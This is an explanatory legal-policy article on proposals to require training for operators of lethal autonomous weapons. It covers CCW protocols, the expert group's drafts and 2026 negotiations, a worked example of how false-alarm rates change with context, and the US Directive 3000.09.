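# Mandatory training of human operators as a rule for autonomous weapons

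## What would a training rule require, and does existing law already require it?

Under the proposed rule of mandatory operator training, a state that fields an autonomous weapon would have to train the people who use it, and in most versions their commanders, to understand how the weapon works, where it fails and what effects to expect. Whether the rule would be mandatory is disputed. The drafts mostly use the word "should", which recommends training but does not require it.

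The weapons in question are lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft under negotiation, describes them as weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An operator still activates, supervises or directs the weapon, a commander decides to use it, and one of them may have set the kind of target it looks for. A fairly simple example would be a munition that circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives on one it finds.

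The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Its members decide by consensus and add rules on particular weapons through separate protocols, which each state may choose whether to join. A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has led the work on LAWS since 2017. Its overarching question, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), is whether these weapons need new regulation and, if so, whether a political agreement would be enough or a binding protocol is needed. In September 2026 the group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. In November it received two more years to turn them into an instrument, whose legal force is still undecided.

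The expert group agrees that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions beforehand. If those duties already require a state to train its operators, a new rule might be unnecessary.

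### Three kinds of training

The word "training" covers three different things in this debate, and delegates often run them together.

Training in the law teaches soldiers whom and what they may attack, and when they must hold back. Training in handling teaches them to work the weapon. For the radar-hunting munition, that means loading it, marking out the search area, launching it and calling it off. Training in the limits of the autonomous functions covers how the weapon itself performs, such as which civilian transmitters the munition tends to mistake for an air-defence radar, and how it behaves when the enemy switches the radar off halfway through the dive or when the data link drops.

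Armies have long taught the law and weapon handling. Training in a weapon's limits is newer, though artillery crews have always learnt how widely their shells scatter. A scatter table describes how far a shell may land from a target that a person chose. A LAWS can also choose the wrong target, so its operator needs to know which objects it is liable to engage by mistake, and in what conditions. A software update can change that behaviour without changing the controls, so an operator who can still handle the weapon may no longer know its limits.

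A government can truthfully report that it trains its LAWS operators even if it has taught them only the rules of war and how to use the controls. The GGE on LAWS draft mostly addresses this by listing "the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" as a subject of training, but it recommends this training rather than requiring it.

### What the treaties already require

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 83, states undertake to include the study of the Conventions and the Protocol in their programmes of military instruction, and any authority responsible for applying them in wartime "shall be fully acquainted" with the text. Under article 87, states must require commanders to ensure that the forces under their command know their obligations. In its casebook, the International Committee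 of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines commanders broadly, from strategic leaders down to non-commissioned members with a few subordinates, so the duty to instruct reaches very low in the ranks. But the required instruction is in the law, and a soldier could complete all of it without learning how a particular weapon performs in fog.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, does not mention training. Its duties fall mainly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking when the expected harm would be excessive.

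The CCW's own protocols come closer to such a rule. Article 14 of Amended Protocol II (1996), on mines and booby-traps, obliges each party to require that armed forces personnel receive training "commensurate with their duties and responsibilities" to comply with the protocol. Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Its article 2 covers the lasers that armies may still use, such as rangefinders, and requires parties to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness, which "shall include training of their armed forces". Article 11 of Protocol V (2003), on unexploded and abandoned munitions, obliges each party to require that its personnel receive training consistent with the protocol. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023) reprints Protocol V with a note that the United Kingdom has not ratified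 it.

Protocol V also has a Technical Annex, which contains the closest thing in the CCW to a provision on weapon-specific training. Under the annex, states "should" maintain programmes so that everyone who handles, transports or uses explosive ordnance is properly trained on the munitions they will deal with. The stated reason is that such training helps the ordnance work reliably and as intended. States apply the whole annex voluntarily.

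| Provision | Verb | Persons covered | Subject of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, art. 83(1) | "undertake" | armed forces, through military instruction | the law |
| Additional Protocol I, art. 83(2) | "shall" | authorities responsible for applying the treaty | the law |
| Additional Protocol I, art. 87(2) | "shall require" | commanders, for those under their command | their legal obligations |
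| Additional Protocol I, art. 57(2) | "shall" | mainly those who plan or decide on attacks | none mentioned |
| Amended Protocol II, art. 14 | "shall require" | armed forces personnel | compliance with the protocol, scaled to duties |
| Protocol IV, art. 2 | "shall include" | armed forces | avoiding permanent blindness when using lasers |
| Protocol V, art. 11 | "shall require" | personnel of the armed forces and relevant agencies | the protocol's provisions |
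| Protocol V, Technical Annex, part 3(c) | "should" | all who handle, transport or use explosive ordnance | the particular munitions |

Existing law mostly requires training in the rules themselves, and says only that training on particular munitions "should" be given. Protocol IV is the exception. It requires training soldiers to avoid blinding people, which has to include something about what the laser does to eyes and at what distance.

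### Do precautions already imply it?

States that see no need for new law can argue, more plausibly than it first appears, that article 57 already requires training. In an ordinary strike, the commander verifies the target by finding out what it is, but a commander who sends the radar-hunting munition over a valley has only a target description and a search area. Verification then means knowing what transmitters the valley contains and how reliably the munition tells them apart. A commander who does not know how reliable the munition is can neither verify its targets nor estimate civilian harm. A state that supplies the munition without teaching its limits therefore makes it impossible for the commander to comply with article 57.

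Under Article 80 of the same treaty, States "shall without delay take all necessary measures" to carry out their obligations. If a commander cannot take precautions without knowing the weapon's limits, then teaching those limits is a necessary measure, and the treaty already requires that training.

Ukraine used similar reasoning in the expert group's last session, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The session was discussing paragraphs on bias, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking. Ukraine's delegate argued that the text should say "must" instead of "should", because reducing bias is part of taking precautions, which is a duty. The delegate mentioned training only briefly, saying that it raises the competence people need to use LAWS.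 But the same argument applies easily to training, perhaps more easily than to bias, because a state can simply decide to train its operators.

For the commander who decides on an attack, the argument seems right. It weakens as one moves away from that person and that moment.

The first difficulty is that an operator who only supervises a LAWS might neither plan nor decide on the attack. Article 57 can still require such a person to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. But an operator who has never learnt what a malfunction looks like will notice little. Read literally, the clause therefore requires less of operators who know less, and a duty to train them has to come from somewhere else.

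Most of the duties in article 57 apply only to attacks, so an army with untrained operators does not breach them in peacetime. When an attack does come, the standard is what was feasible. Protocol V gives a typical definition of feasible precautions as those "practicable or practicably possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A state that rushed a new weapon to the front could therefore argue that it had no time to train operators. Article 80 weakens this defence because its requirement to act "without delay" also applies in peacetime, but a court would first have to accept the whole chain of inference.

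A government could also accept that somebody must know the limits but deny that it has to be the operator. Engineers could build the limits into the planning software, so that it rejects a search area containing an airport. A specialist on the staff could advise the commander, much as legal advisers do under article 82. For some weapons, these alternatives may work better than training operators. Article 57 therefore implies that the knowledge must exist somewhere in the system, which is a weaker requirement than training each operator.

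Finally, some states have not joined Additional Protocol I, including the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye. Many states regard the core of article 57 as customary law that binds all states, but Türkiye deliberately left that question open. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, its delegate accepted the elements on the understanding that they create no new obligations. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating existing duties, and only to the extent that each state already has them. The delegate added that Türkiye, by accepting the elements, was not admitting that the formulations reflect customary law.

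### What an explicit rule would add

Russia holds that existing law suffices. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. Austria argued at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine the law. The disagreement matters for training because, as long as the duty to train is only implied, each defence ministry decides what it requires, and one may conclude that a slide on the laws of war is enough.

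A training rule that restates existing law can still be useful, provided it is more precise. The ICRC (2026) makes a similar case for the neighbouring provisions on human judgement and control, saying that they rest on existing IHL and that the specific measures give practical guidance on how to carry it out. An explicit training rule could specify who needs training, in what, and by what point. It could also cover the supervising operator, whom article 57 covers only in part. In the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom asks the expert group for wording that covers the whole chain of command and control, "in particular" those operating LAWS.

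A training rule can also be easier to check. To show that a commander neglected precautions, an investigator has to reconstruct what that person knew and could have done at the time, usually from records held by the accused state. It is simpler to establish whether a course exists, whether it covers the weapon's known failures and whether the operator passed it before deployment. Protocol V already provides a forum for raising these questions, since its parties hold conferences that consider national implementation, including annual national reporting.

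The checking would not go very deep. A syllabus on a weapon's limits is also a list of its weaknesses, which no army will publish, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the elements should oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. States would therefore be reporting on themselves. A certificate would also be better evidence that operators attended the training than that they understood it. The chair of the expert group had the same problem when drafting a nearby paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation on 3 September that, because understanding is difficult to ensure, the revised text would ensure only that the system *can* be understood.

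A badly worded training rule might leave the law slightly weaker than no rule at all. The December 2025 draft listed training among things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Ukraine's reasoning would place training within those obligations, but the phrase puts it outside them, which would strongly support a government that wished to deny any implied duty to train. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign for a treaty on these weapons, called for deleting the phrase so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules.

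### Precedents for a binding duty

Nothing in the CCW's practice prevents a strong training rule. Three of its protocols already contain binding training duties, and states that Additional Protocol I does not bind, including the United States and India, have joined all three. Neither country could easily argue that a duty to train soldiers is foreign to the CCW or intrudes into military affairs.

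The simplest option would be to copy the clause on mines. If the instrument became a protocol, and each party had to train its personnel to comply with it, the other provisions would determine much of what the training covered. The GGE on LAWS draft, for example, prohibits using a LAWS if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as IHL requires. Nobody can comply with that prohibition without knowing the weapon's limits. A standard clause requiring training in the rules would therefore also require training in the weapon, though again by inference.

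Protocol IV is the closer model. It bans one class of laser and regulates the use of the rest, and Bruun and colleagues report growing support for the same two-tier structure for LAWS. The protocol also counts training as one of the precautions. Ukraine's reasoning depends on that step, but article 57 leaves it to interpretation. A similar clause for autonomous weapons might oblige states to take all feasible precautions against unintended engagements, including training commanders and operators in the limits of the autonomous functions. Most delegations would already be familiar with the duty to take precautions from existing law. The training requirement would be new only in its subject, and Protocol V's annex has recommended something like it for ordinary munitions since 2003.

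## What do the Geneva texts say about training, and how binding are they?

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 do not mention training, the expert group's 2023 report has one line on it, and the chair's draft of December 2025 has two clauses on it. The drafters became more exact about who should learn what, but they never used a stronger verb than "should".

The legal meaning of a provision depends mostly on its verb. "Shall" is treaty language and creates a duty, while "must", in a text that is not a treaty, usually restates a duty that states already have. On 3 September 2026, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, dropped a paragraph on manufacturing LAWS. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

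Training raises a similar difficulty. Saying that states "should" train operators is progress if they have no duty to do so yet, but it understates the law if the duty to take precautions already implies a duty to train.

| Text | Who should learn | What they should learn | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | no one named | nothing named | none |
| Expert group's report, 2019 | personnel | unspecified | "can include" |
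| Expert group's report, 2023 | human operators | unspecified | "should", when necessary |
| December 2025 draft, Box IV, para. 4 | chain of command and human operators | capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | "should" |
| December 2025 draft, Box V, para. 3 | personnel | guidance and instructions, plus the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions | "should" |
| British proposal, 2 September 2026 | chain of command and control, especially those operating LAWS | no change proposed | no change proposed |

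### From the guiding principles to the 2023 report

Three of the guiding principles imply a need for training at most, and fairly weakly, and none of the three mentions it. Principle (c) says that human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and that the right kind of interaction depends partly on the weapon's capabilities. An operator who knows nothing of those capabilities could hardly interact with the weapon as the principle intends. Principle (d) says that accountability must be ensured, including through a responsible chain of human command and control, but it covers only who answers for an attack and doesn't specify what that person has to know. Principle (g) recommends risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment, which a state could carry out through engineering alone.

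The expert group's own 2019 report went slightly further. It lists "training personnel" among the measures states can take to reduce risk, along with understandable interfaces and written doctrine. But the report introduces the list with "can include", which is weaker than a recommendation.

The group adopted its next important text in May 2023. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises it as saying that states must ensure that they comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. The text adds that, "when necessary", states should limit the types of target, limit the duration, area and scale of the operation, and provide appropriate training and instructions for human operators. These measures are optional as long as the state complies with the law. A state that complied without training anybody would therefore not have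 gone against the text, though it is hard to see how it could do so.

The 2023 line also leaves out commanders, who make the decisions that article 57 governs. It does not specify what operators should learn, so a course in working the controls would satisfy it.

States had meanwhile submitted rival proposals that differed sharply in legal form. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States offered draft articles that stayed close to existing IHL. A group of European states, including France and Germany, proposed a two-tier approach in which states would rule out weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. The European proposal includes training among the measures for preserving human responsibility. The training is meant to give decision-makers and operators an understanding of a system's effects and how it is likely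 to interact with its surroundings, which is much more specific than the 2023 report. A third group, mostly Latin American, drafted a sixth CCW protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Any training provision in such a protocol could use "shall", as the older protocols do.

### Two training clauses in one draft

The chair's rolling text, which he began circulating in 2024, left open the choice between these forms. The disarmament organisation Article 36 reproduced an early version in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). The opening of that version describes the contents as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same sentences. It also postponed the question of how binding any "should" would be.

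By 18 December 2025 the GGE on LAWS draft dealt with training in two places, for two different purposes.

Under Box IV of the draft, states should ensure that the capabilities and limitations of LAWS, and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". The draft gives two means: testing, including realistic simulations, and "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for the chain of command and the operators. Because the recommendation covers the result as well as the means, a state falls short if its operators complete a course and still misjudge the weapon. However, the clause does not specify who has to understand the weapon. A ministry could argue that it is enough for its test engineers to understand it, and only the list of trainees suggests otherwise.

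Under the accountability clause in Box V, states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and instructions, and training, to promote human responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. The training is meant to help personnel understand both the instructions and the weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". The clause recommends only that states provide training, so a state has followed it once it has given the course. On content, however, it is the best clause in the draft because it ties the training to particular conditions. Operators who learnt how a munition behaves over open sea would need more training before using it near a port.

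"Personnel" is broader than "operators". It could include the technicians who load target descriptions into the weapon or the staff officers who choose the search area, and mistakes by either could make the weapon attack the wrong object. But the draft does not define the term, so a state could read it as narrowly as it liked.

Training supports accountability partly because an operator who has learnt that a munition confuses weather radars with air-defence radars cannot later plead ignorance. But a ministry could also use the operator's course certificate to blame them for a defect in the weapon.

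Box V also lists training alongside firmer requirements. Under the neighbouring paragraphs, states "must" ensure individual accountability, prevent and suppress violations, and keep effective mechanisms for investigating incidents. Training is one of the few measures that Box V only recommends. But Box V lacks the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which opens Box IV and seems to put training outside those obligations. A government arguing that training is already a legal duty would therefore do better to rely on Box V.

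In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the accountability clause because its measures help users gain a functional understanding of the system, which the campaign considers a key component of meaningful human control. It urged states to keep such elements and use them as the basis for negotiating binding rules.

Neither clause sets a point at which training expires. Box IV applies "throughout the entire life cycle", which implies some retraining. It recommends a fresh legal review, but not fresh training, after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. When the chair discussed the draft with observers in an online consultation on 28 January 2026, there was a call for new training whenever a system is modified, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*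 (Acheson, 2026), written for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will.

The call addresses a real problem, because an operator's knowledge becomes outdated as soon as the weapon behaves differently. But taken literally, it would require an army that updates its drones' software every week to retrain every crew each time, which would be impossible and, for most updates, unjustified. A workable rule would probably use the same threshold as legal reviews and require new training only when a change affects target selection or the weapon's expected effects.

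### The bargaining of September 2026

The chair revised the draft several times before the final session. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026), lists a new rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July and a further revision of 3 September. During these revisions, he moved legal reviews into a separate paragraph. A speaker for Utrecht University approved of the verb "must" in that paragraph, saying that most states already have a legal duty to review new weapons (United Nations 2026, transcript of 2 September). Training stayed in the next paragraph with the other measures for understanding the weapon.

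Delegations spent little of that day on training. They argued much more about testing, where Australia and Ukraine wanted realistic simulations and the United Kingdom wanted simulations only when necessary. They also disagreed over whether a system has to be predictable, explainable and traceable, and to what standard.

The United Kingdom made the most detailed proposal on who should receive training. Its delegate pointed out that people exercise control over a weapon at different points in the chain of command, so guidance, training and instructions should reach the whole chain, and those operating LAWS in particular. The December wording named the chain of command and the operators side by side, while the UK proposal would make the operators part of the chain. The change hardly matters for a soldier, but it might for a civilian contractor who runs a weapon under a service agreement. A government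 could say that the contractor stands outside the military chain and so outside the clause, whereas the December wording covered any human operator.

Ukraine supported the training clause too. It asked for "must" in the paragraphs on bias but not in the training clause, although its argument about precautions would have justified the word there.

The next morning, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair changed the goal of the training from a weapon whose limits are understood to one whose limits can be understood.

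The chair's reason, that understanding is hard to ensure, is fair, because no government can promise that an operator understands a weapon. But the change makes the goal a system that can be understood, rather than an operator who understands it. A state can show that a system can be understood by producing a clear manual and a well-designed screen, even if nobody has read the manual. Under the December wording, training was one of the two ways to reach the goal, and poor training meant missing it. The new wording would still recommend training, but a state could reach the goal with poor training, or conceivably with none. The phrase "understood well enough to pass a realistic test" would have met the chair's concern just as well, and a state can check whether operators pass.

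### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript of the chair's presentation the following week to the preparatory committee for the review conference confirms that his change was kept. He told the committee that the measures for reducing risk depend on one condition, that it is possible to understand how a LAWS will be used and what it is likely to do in different situations.

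He did not quote the training clauses, so his account does not show whether the British wording was added or which parts of the December clauses remained. The December draft is an unreliable guide to the adopted text because delegations changed a great deal in the last week. Austria complained to the committee that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

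A statement by Türkiye gives some indirect evidence about whether the training paragraph says "must" or "should". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate expressed a reservation about "must" hours before the adoption and listed the paragraphs concerned. The list includes paragraph 37, on legal reviews. If the order of the earlier drafts held, the paragraph on understanding and training is number 38, which is not on the list. The delegate said that the list was not exhaustive, so the omission proves nothing. But Türkiye had strong reason to mention a new "must" on training, so "should" is by far the more likely verb.

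The call for retraining after modifications also became somewhat weaker. France told the preparatory committee that legal reviews of modified systems were among the elements missing from the report, and the United States said that the group needed more time on when and how to review modifications. A retraining rule could have used the threshold for those reviews, but the states have not yet agreed on that threshold.

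The report's characterisation of LAWS affects whom the training clauses cover. The chair put on record on 4 September that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It includes a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as enemy radars, but not cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. Operators in those cases may also need to know a good deal about how the weapon behaves, but the training recommended in the elements on LAWS would not extend to them.

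### The mandate of November 2026

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026, for Reuters) reported that states had promised to develop new rules within two years but had left open whether the rules would be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the English text, in which states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

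Choosing the word "elaborate" took hours. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Løvold names Russia as the state that refused the word. The previous review conference, in 2021, had already asked the group to elaborate "possible measures", but now the group has to produce an instrument. A mandate that leaves the instrument's legal status open can still lead to a treaty. In December 2002 CCW members agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling its legal status, and a year later they adopted Protocol V, although that mandate, unlike the new one, did say "negotiate".

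According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), the final document also requires the group to consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Its report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Training could come under any of the three subjects. If it comes only under helpful measures, it will probably remain something states "should" do.

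### Who wants a binding rule

The United States argued before the conference for a non-binding instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, the US said in its working paper of 4 November that states could revise such an instrument more easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The US also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on LAWS.

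For training, the argument from changing technology is weak. A treaty clause could require states to teach operators a weapon's current limitations without listing them, so it would not become outdated as weapons changed. The argument from speed is better, since ratification takes years. But any state can train its operators now, without a binding or non-binding instrument, and a binding rule would matter mainly for states that do not.

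Russia told the preparatory committee that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye's statement of 4 September goes further in one respect, saying that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. On that view, the training clauses should remain a record of where governments agree, and their "should" would not later become an obligation.

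On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a new protocol, with a draft ready in 2027 and 25 days of meetings that year. Support for binding rules has grown quickly. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW members. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call on CCW members to proceed to negotiations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against. In November Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, and Farge reported around 100.

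These majorities have little force inside the CCW, where one objection can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the convention. The majority could adopt the words "shall train" there without Russia's agreement, but the rule would bind only the states that joined, and some of the countries most likely to field these weapons would stay out. South Africa wants a treaty but warned the preparatory committee against moving the talks elsewhere.

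Some compromise between the two camps is possible. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their IHL obligations with LAWS, and India wanted the group to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at home. Training would suit such exchanges, because a government can describe who takes its courses without revealing much about the weapon. Switzerland still wants a binding instrument but would accept a combination of legally and politically binding parts. The prohibitions would almost certainly go into the legally binding part, but training could easily end up in the other. Protocol V, adopted in 2003, puts training on particular munitions in a voluntary annex.

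## How does training serve context-appropriate human judgement and control?

In the Geneva texts, training is a means to a broader aim. Under Box III of the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. The amount of human involvement required depends on the weapon and the situation. A crew that switches on a ship's missile defences in open sea may need to do little more than watch, but that would be far too little involvement for a munition that searches for vehicles to attack near a town.

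The draft lists five measures through which states should ensure such judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention
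- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

The draft covers training in Boxes IV and V rather than in this list, but several of the listed measures depend on it, notably anticipating the weapon's effects and deactivating it in time. The limit on self-modification also keeps training useful, because a weapon that changed its own mission parameters would soon behave differently from the one the operator had studied.

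### What became of the phrase

In 2025, the chair submitted a background paper on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and eleven European states submitted a working paper on the "human element". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes both. Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

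The 2026 elements seem to have dropped "context-appropriate". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented them to the preparatory committee. Türkiye's delegate used the same words on 4 September in a prepared legal statement, where shorthand is less likely.

Without "context-appropriate", the standard looks slightly stricter, because its name no longer suggests that governments may vary it. Türkiye guarded against that reading as part of its general reservation about new obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the words do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other states need not share this interpretation, but none could easily claim that the whole group had rejected it.

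It may matter more that by July 2026 the draft's measures no longer restricted LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to restore the restriction. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC cites a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

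The lack of a restriction on target types makes an operator's task harder in a way that training can hardly fix. The operator of a weapon that attacks only tanks mainly has to know what it misidentifies as a tank. But if the weapon may also attack buses, somebody has to know whether a particular bus still has soldiers in it when the weapon strikes, which no course can teach.

### Meaningful human control

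Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states advocated it in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025. That month Stop Killer Robots (2025) called for prohibitions and positive obligations to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

"Meaningful" suggests a minimum below which a person has no real control in any context, while "context-appropriate" suggests an amount that varies. A government could therefore argue that in some contexts the right amount after launch is zero. But neither phrase has a settled definition, and some governments combine them. The Cove quotes British defence doctrine as seeking meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

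Under a fixed minimum of human control, training helps operators use the control they have. A variable standard would also let a government cite good training as a reason why its operators need less control after launch.

### From the test range to the decision to launch

The radar-hunting munition shows how training is supposed to work. Engineers first fly it against military radars, civilian transmitters and decoys, and record what it attacks and in what conditions. Instructors teach the results to commanders and operators. A commander considering an attack then compares the valley with the test conditions and judges whether the munition's effects can be anticipated and limited there. If they can, the commander sets the search area, time limit and permitted target types accordingly; if not, Box III prohibits the attack.

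Without proper tests, instructors can only repeat the manufacturer's claims. This may be worse than teaching nothing, because it gives operators unfounded confidence. If the tests are good but nobody teaches the results, a commander may send a munition over a valley with a weather station, unaware of a risk that the engineers could have explained.

A trained commander can still go wrong by assuming that results from a desert test range will hold in a busy port. To avoid this, the commander needs to know what the tests covered and to learn from intelligence officers what is in the area now. The commander also needs a way to act on this knowledge. If the software cannot exclude a weather station, for example, from the search area, the only safe choice is not to launch.

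### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

A hypothetical weapon searches roads for enemy military vehicles. It detects 95% of them, wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, and attacks whatever it flags. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, since it classifies about 98% of vehicles correctly.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to a motorway with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are targets. The weapon finds 19 of the targets but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 vehicles, or about 20, so only about 49% of its attacks hit a real target. On a quieter road with 200 vehicles and the same 20 targets, it again finds 19 but wrongly flags only three or four vehicles, so about 84% of its attacks hit a real target.

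In general, if there are *T* targets and *N* other vehicles, and the weapon has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of correct attacks = *Td* / (*Td* + *Nf*).

Testing can supply *d* and *f*, but *T* and *N* depend on the place and time, so the manufacturer cannot give the answer in advance.

| Invented setting | Expected correct attacks | Expected wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are correct | Share of vehicles classified correctly |
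|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway: 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles | 19.0 | 19.6 | 49% | 97.9% |
| Quiet road: 20 targets among 200 vehicles | 19.0 | 3.6 | 84% | 97.7% |
| Quiet road later: 5 targets among 200 vehicles | 4.8 | 3.9 | 55% | 97.9% |

On the motorway, the advertised accuracy is slightly higher than on the quiet road, but the weapon attacks more than five times as many wrong vehicles. An operator who has learnt only the 98% figure would have no reason to prefer either road.

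The last row shows why time limits matter. If most of the enemy vehicles leave and civilian traffic replaces them, an attack that the commander had good reason to approve in the morning may be indefensible by noon, even though the weapon works as before. A cap of five engagements on the motorway would reduce the number of wrong vehicles hit from about 20 to two or three, but half of the weapon's attacks would still be wrong.

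Real weapons would be harder to judge because *d* and *f* also change. If dust or unfamiliar farm machinery doubled the false-alarm rate on the quiet road, the share of correct attacks would fall from 84% to about 73%. Operators therefore need to learn which conditions change the weapon's error rates, as well as how to combine those rates with local traffic. IHL sets no percentage at which an attack becomes unlawful, but a commander who expects 98% of attacks to be correct when the true figure is 49% cannot properly weigh the civilian harm.

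### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is probably the fullest national rule. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. Judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The American standard is therefore close to the Geneva one, but does not use the word "control".

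Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy. The departments must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. For weapons that need senior review, three high-ranking officials must verify before fielding that the training, doctrine and interfaces demonstrably allow people to exercise appropriate judgement.

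The interface must be readily understandable "to trained operators", give clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers may so assume that the user has been trained, which makes an untrained user more dangerous.

The United States also promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Under its training clause, states should train the personnel who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand the systems well enough to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI generally, so it also applies to software that only advises a commander.

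| | Box V, December 2025 draft | Directive 3000.09 | 2023 Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | "personnel" | operators and commanders | people who use military AI or approve its use |
| Conditions to cover | anticipated circumstances of use | realistic operations, including enemy action | none listed |
| Check on the training | none | certification, and senior verification for some weapons | none |
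| Force | recommendation | binding inside the department | recommendation |

The reference to enemy action improves on Box V. An opponent who knows how the radar-hunting munition works may place a transmitter beside a hospital, and an operator who has studied only the munition's normal behaviour might not expect it.

The senior review does not cover operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they target only objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. But the waiver covers only the review, so the military departments would still have to train operators and certify that they had done so. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability concerns that autonomous weapons raise. The directive's main weakness as a training rule is that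 the Defense Department can rewrite it.

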